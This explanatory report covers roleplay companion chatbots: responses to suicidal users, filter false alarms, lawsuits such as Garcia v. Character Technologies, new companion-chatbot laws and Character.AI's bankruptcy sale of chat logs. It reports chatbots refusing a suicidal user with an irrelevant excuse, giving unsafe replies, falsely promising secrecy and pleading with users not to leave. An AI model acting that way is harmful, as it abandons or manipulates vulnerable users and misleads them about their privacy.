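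In the slides by Wei and colleagues, a chatbot flatly refuses a suicidal user, saying it can't provide instructions for illegal activities, though the user never asked for any. Parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues preferred soft stops to abrupt refusals. Blocking a message is worse still because it doesn't acknowledge the user at all, and the user may try again in words the filter doesn't recognise.

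An in-character reply keeps the story intact, and a good writer could make Maren's concern moving. But the model has to express that concern while its character definition calls for cruelty. An affectionate character doesn't guarantee a safe reply either, as the Daenerys character's replies to Sewell Setzer showed.

Briefly stepping out of character comes closest to suicide prevention expert Christine Yu Moutier's advice to direct the user to human help. Some users would accept this. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* supported intervention in cases of suicide, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". A short interruption for a serious reason leaves Maren just as nasty in the rest of the story.

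The wording still needs care. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of roleplay companions, cites Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's paper *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*. A lonely person who has just confided in Maren may take "I'm only a program" as confirmation that nobody is there. The message should therefore focus on who can help.

The user may also decline the redirection. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies these cases, and its coding scheme suggests that a second reply could ask the user to keep talking, go where other people are, and move away from anything they could use to hurt themselves. The chatbot shouldn't bring Maren back until the user has made clear that they were speaking as Aldric. Even then, the story can continue without her encouraging his death.

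Ending the chat altogether would take away support that some users value. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, one person appreciated having space to sort out their thoughts before raising them with a human therapist. Others found the support hollow. One complained that a chatbot had praised them for eating a slice of toast, and another that it mostly repeated what they had said. A plain-spoken chatbot that keeps directing users to other people seems the best compromise, but nobody appears to have compared these four responses in a trial.

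### False alarms and lost characters

Dark fiction is full of threats, murders and despair, so it sets off filters more often than chats about everyday topics do. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who writes 90 messages in a story has a 60% chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁰) of at least one needless interruption. If it wrongly flags 5% of the messages in a murder story, the chance is 99%. People who see the crisis pop-up every evening will probably learn to close it without reading it, which makes it less useful when they need it.

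A safeguard can also take away a character that someone loves. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. Platform changes and service interruptions came up repeatedly, and some users felt grief or guilt even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so these reactions may be much rarer among ordinary users.

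Before Character.AI closed its chats to minors, Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chats could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern asked the state for a public warning. The company said it had consulted experts, gradually reduced teenagers' hours, and given them lists of other forums and mental health resources. No published study seems to have examined what happened to these teenagers afterwards.

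404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes adult users' anger at Character.AI's new filters, age checks, advertisements and replacement models. One user thought the new model made characters generic. The company made these changes partly for safety and partly to cut costs.

### Moves to less restricted services

404 Media found five Reddit forums devoted to finding alternatives to Character.AI or resisting its changes. But people who complain about a service often keep using it, and one popular post, "I'm no longer addicted, I guess", suggests that others simply stopped.

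The company's service lost about 8 million monthly users, although the under-18 restriction was supposed to remove only about 2 million. The other 6 million may have included adults, minors who had given false ages, and people who had lost interest. Nobody has shown how many of those who left joined another character platform.

Research on social media gives a little evidence that users don't switch platforms in large numbers. No child in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* reported switching, perhaps because their friends were still on the old platform. Users of character chats don't have that tie, and they can find another mafia-husband character on JanitorAI in a few minutes.

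When a chatbot service closes, which services its users move to matters as much as how many of them move. Of the 15 other platforms Wei and colleagues tested, 13 gave unsafe answers more often than Character.AI. If a new service does three times as much harm per user as the old one, and everyone who doesn't move stops chatting, closing the old service would reduce total harm only if fewer than a third of its users moved.

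Researchers could look for a jump in visits to other platforms after 25 November 2025, but they couldn't tell from visits alone who had come from Character.AI. A better study would follow volunteers' app and browser use through a change in the rules. Even that could miss people who switched to characters that run on their own computers, because those don't need a website.

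## Law, liability and the sale of Character.AI

No American court appears to have decided whether a company is liable when one of its characters harms a user. The closest is an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son Sewell. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what had happened to Sewell.

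### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments and courts to punish speech, barred Garcia's whole lawsuit. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out the company's two main arguments. The first was that courts had often dismissed claims that media companies' speech had led a minor to suicide or murder. The second was that users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, which Garcia was asking the court to change.

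Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion about how platforms moderate posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove a particular view carries out a human choice, but that this is less clear when the owners let an AI tool decide what is hateful.

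This doubt applies more to some parts of a roleplay than to others. Maren's creator chose to make her a proud poisoner, and the user chose to have the duke insult her. Nobody chose her next sentence, which the software drew at random from the likely ones. But a novelist who rolls dice to decide what a villain does next is still writing a novel. A court that looked at the whole story would find plenty of human expression in it.

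The free-speech group FIRE argues in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the law should treat AI output like expression made with any other tool. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, adds that the alternative is to let the government decide what AI may produce. If a villain's lines don't count as speech, a legislature could ban cruel characters for adults with little justification.

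Even if courts treat a chatbot's lines as speech, some restrictions will still be lawful. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. Under these rulings, a state could probably keep minors away from sexual roleplay more easily than from violent roleplay with a character like Maren.

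FIRE urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. She refused in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026), so no higher court has reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. The free speech argument continues in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

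### Whether the app is a defective product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* gives the example of a soda bottle that explodes as someone puts it in the fridge. The defect can be a manufacturing error, a design flaw or a missing warning.

Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in a case over *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway therefore separated what the characters said from how the company had built the app. Garcia had complained about what they said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also that the app didn't confirm ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave characters human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app was a product insofar as the claims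 concerned design defects like these.

She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. This weakens the distinction, because every reply depends on some design choice, so a plaintiff who can't sue over a villain's insults could sue over the training that produced them.

Research on safer training may help plaintiffs. In many states, they can prove a design defect by showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. SaRFT, the training method that Zhao and colleagues tested, recovered many lost refusals with little effect on roleplay. A platform would have to explain why it hadn't tried something similar. It could correctly reply that nobody has yet shown that the method works on millions of characters.

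Suppliers may be liable too. Conway let claims against Google proceed, partly because Garcia alleged that Character.AI couldn't have run without Google's computing services. Conway also thought Google might have known of the danger, since its employees had warned in 2021 that users could read too much into a model's words. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a court can't consider at this stage what Google did afterwards to correct the problem.

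Design claims have since gone further against social media companies. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for allegedly addictive features that harmed a child's mental health. A chatbot company that trains its models to prolong conversations could face a similar claim, regardless of its characters' personas.

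### Who answers for a character that a user wrote

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The protection doesn't cover material that the website helped create. On a character platform, one user writes the character's definition, another chats with the character, and the company's model generates the replies.

| Text | Who wrote it | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
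|---|---|---|
| Maren's public description | Her creator | Probably |
| Her greeting | Her creator | Probably |
| Her next reply | The company's model, using the creator's and user's text | Probably not |
| A reply that the user has rewritten | The user | Probably, for the rewritten words |

The platform could therefore lose its protection as soon as the chatbot replies to Maren's first message. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, in support of the view that it doesn't cover a chatbot's own words. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended the protection to generative AI.

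A platform could still argue that its model only carried out the creator's instructions. The argument would be more convincing for a character whose creator wrote pages of detailed cruelty than for one defined as "cold mafia husband". The closest ruling concerns advertising. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a March 2026 decision by a federal court in California. If other courts follow it, platforms could have no protection for advertisements that their AI tools produce.

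Many cases may never reach the question of whether Section 230 applies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts have judged claims about an AI system's design without discussing it. An injured user could also sue the character's creator, but most creators are anonymous hobbyists who couldn't pay damages and had no control over the model.

### The settlements and Kentucky's suit

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle cases in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. The amount is secret. Because of the settlements, the families never had to prove that the app had caused the harm, which would probably have been the hardest part of their case.

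Kentucky's lawsuit has an advantage because a state enforcing consumer protection law can generally seek penalties for unfair or deceptive practices without showing that they caused a particular injury. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), Kentucky alleges, among other things, that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

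These allegations remain unproven. Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits but not a state's enforcement of its consumer laws, so Kentucky may still be able to get a judgment. Collecting money from a company that has sold everything would be harder.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators and regulators have mostly written rules for chatbots that form relationships with people, whatever the character's morals.

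| Measure | Date | Services covered | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force January 2026 | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship and meet social needs | Suicide protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, extra rules for known minors |
| New York's AI companion law | In force November 2025 | Companions that remember users and ask about their feelings | Suicide protocol, regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
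| GUARD Act | Introduced in the US Senate October 2025 | Chatbots, with stricter rules for companions | Age verification, no companions for minors |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Seven companies | Answers to the regulator's questions |
| EU AI Act | Bans from February 2025, disclosure from August 2026 | AI systems that interact with people | No seriously harmful manipulation, disclosure that the system is AI |
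| Australia's online safety codes | In force March 2026 | Services that can produce restricted material, including companion chatbots | Age checks for sexual, self-harm and similar content |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Draft published December 2025 | Public services that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally | Two-hour reminders, human help in a crisis, limits on content |

California's law does not ban villainous personas. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might think it was human, and few people would think that of a fantasy character such as a queen with dragons. Operators must also have a protocol, for adults as well as minors, to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Read strictly, this requirement could affect a tragedy in which a character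 kills herself.

California law requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Operators must also take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from showing these users sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as self-harm or sex, so a version of Maren with those limits could be exempt.

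New York's reminders go to adults too, at the start of a conversation and then at least every three hours. By Character.AI's own figures, its average user spends no more than two hours a day on the service, so the later reminders would reach only unusually heavy users. Several chatbot safety laws in other states take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek.

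The GUARD Act, as introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further by requiring adults to verify their ages and barring minors from all AI companions, including those that play gentle characters. The bill would also make it a crime to knowingly offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, asked Character.AI, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they develop and approve characters and make money from engagement. These questions are relevant to dark characters, but the inquiry itself imposes no safety rules and does not cover JanitorAI, the second-busiest platform in the study by Wei and colleagues.

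In the EU, an abusive boyfriend character is lawful in itself. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to adults and children, but only when a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A character that begs a user not to log off probably wouldn't breach the ban if the user stayed for only one more minute. The case would be stronger if the character had pleaded like this for months with someone whose health was suffering.

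Australia's codes come closer to regulating dark material, because their requirements depend on what a service can produce. Adults can still access this material, but they may have to prove their age. In October 2025 the regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Character.AI and the companies behind Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. The notices covered smaller services that the American inquiry had left out.

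China's draft rules would restrict fiction the most. They would prohibit content that promotes violence, obscenity or crime, for adults as well as children, which could rule out many of the villains on Character.AI. They would also require a human to take over when a user expresses an intention to die by suicide, and require companies to get consent before using people's conversations to train models.

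These measures do little about someone who runs a downloaded model at home. They put duties on companies that offer a service, but a home user is both operator and customer. The EU exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

### Adult choice and child protection

People who want fewer restrictions argue that adults are entitled to read, write and act out cruel stories. Dana, who rehearses leaving an abusive boyfriend, would get less from the practice if a law required characters like Ryan to be considerate. Companies facing large damages may also remove more than the law requires, since they gain little from any single dark character and could lose millions over one.

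Garcia's supporters see the company as the maker of a dangerous product. In Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, her co-counsel, Meetali Jain, welcomed the ruling as recognition of Garcia's right to hold technology companies accountable. The company knows the most about the risk and is best placed to reduce it. A parent can't inspect a model's training, and a child can't judge what a year of intimate conversation will do.

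Both sides could accept a good deal of regulation. The law could require a chatbot to respond properly to a suicidal user and forbid it to deny being a machine, while still letting it play a poisoner like Maren. Lawmakers can protect children mainly through duties like these, without deciding which stories adults may enjoy.

Age checks are harder to agree on because an adult may have to give an identity document to a company that already has a record of her sexual fantasies. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that her records may end up with a different company from the one she trusted.

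### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the Character.AI Team said the company wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets, free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's banker said litigation and regulation had deterred bidders.

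Disney made an opening offer of $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. The licence does not include the app or the chats. Anyone could bid for the rest of the company, and 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a buyer of the platform and its data. The standard contract the company filed in November contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

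On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Hong found that the bidder had been formed the day before. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, saying that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) summarises their argument that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data again. The coalition also complained that the company had told bidders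 about safety failures and legal risks that it hadn't disclosed to the court.

Bidding at the 1 December auction more than tripled the price. The next day, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won its licence and claims for $20 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash and that an investment fund, Octave Fund I, is behind the buyer. The two bids total about 2% of the $2.5 billion valuation at which investors sold their shares in 2024.

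Neither sale is final. Judge Brendan Shannon has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December. If the platform sale falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy it.

Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale of user data. It says the buyer will keep the platform running, and that the chats are moving with it so that people can continue their stories. This is a fair point, because someone who has written with the same character for a year would be upset to find it gone. But the buyer could still use the chats for something else later. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that, under the November agreement, promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

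The company also says it won't transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. That would meet a large part of the states' objection, but not all of it. A teenager who claimed to be 21 has an adult account. Someone who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is now an adult, so excluding accounts by their owners' present age could leave three years of a child's conversations in the sale. The states argue that the law protects chats "created when they were minors".

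### Why roleplay logs are unusually sensitive

A roleplay log can reveal more than a list of purchases because it may contain months of a user's fears, sexual interests and family quarrels, in their own words. Garcia told the US Senate that chatbots' memory captures a "psychiatric profile" of children (Garcia, 2025). Character.AI also links the chats to IP addresses and its internal risk scores.

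Removing names from chats offers little protection. Suppose a user mentions a town where one in 500 users lives, a job that one in 200 has, and a birthday that one in 365 shares. If these facts are unrelated, one user in 36.5 million would match all three by chance, or an average of 0.6 other people among 21 million accounts. A long chat may contain dozens of such facts. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quotes a privacy analyst who says that AI also makes it easier to infer sensitive traits.

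Another danger is that someone who reads a roleplay log may mistake fiction for fact. The user who plays Aldric has helped plan a fictional murder in detail, writing in the first person. An insurer, employer or stalker who saw the log without its context could draw a false conclusion about him. The log may also contain true confessions in the same voice, so software that sorts users by risk could treat an imagined murder as a threat and a real cry for help as part of the plot.

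Some characters encouraged people to confide by promising secrecy. Jones quotes a therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Smalley reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found a similar promise from a chatbot, although the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

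A new owner could also use the chat logs to keep people talking. The logs show which apology brought a user back and what made her jealous. The owner could use this to write a better story or to design a character that she finds almost impossible to leave.

Deleting the chats may not remove everything the company learned from them. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that people can sometimes extract it. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models as well as data in earlier cases, including a 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected information from children under 13. The states have asked Shannon to exclude some sensitive data from the sale, along with models trained on it. Losing those models would be a much bigger loss to the buyer than losing 2.1 million accounts,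 since the characters can't generate replies without a model.

The Justice Department's bankruptcy office appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November to advise Shannon independently on these questions. Shannon could approve the sale as it stands, block the transfer of some data, or make the buyer keep the old privacy promises. Saubestre, the analyst Smalley quotes, would require customers to opt in before their data is transferred. Current users could respond to the request the next time they open the app, but people who left years ago may never see it, in which case their chats would stay out of the sale.
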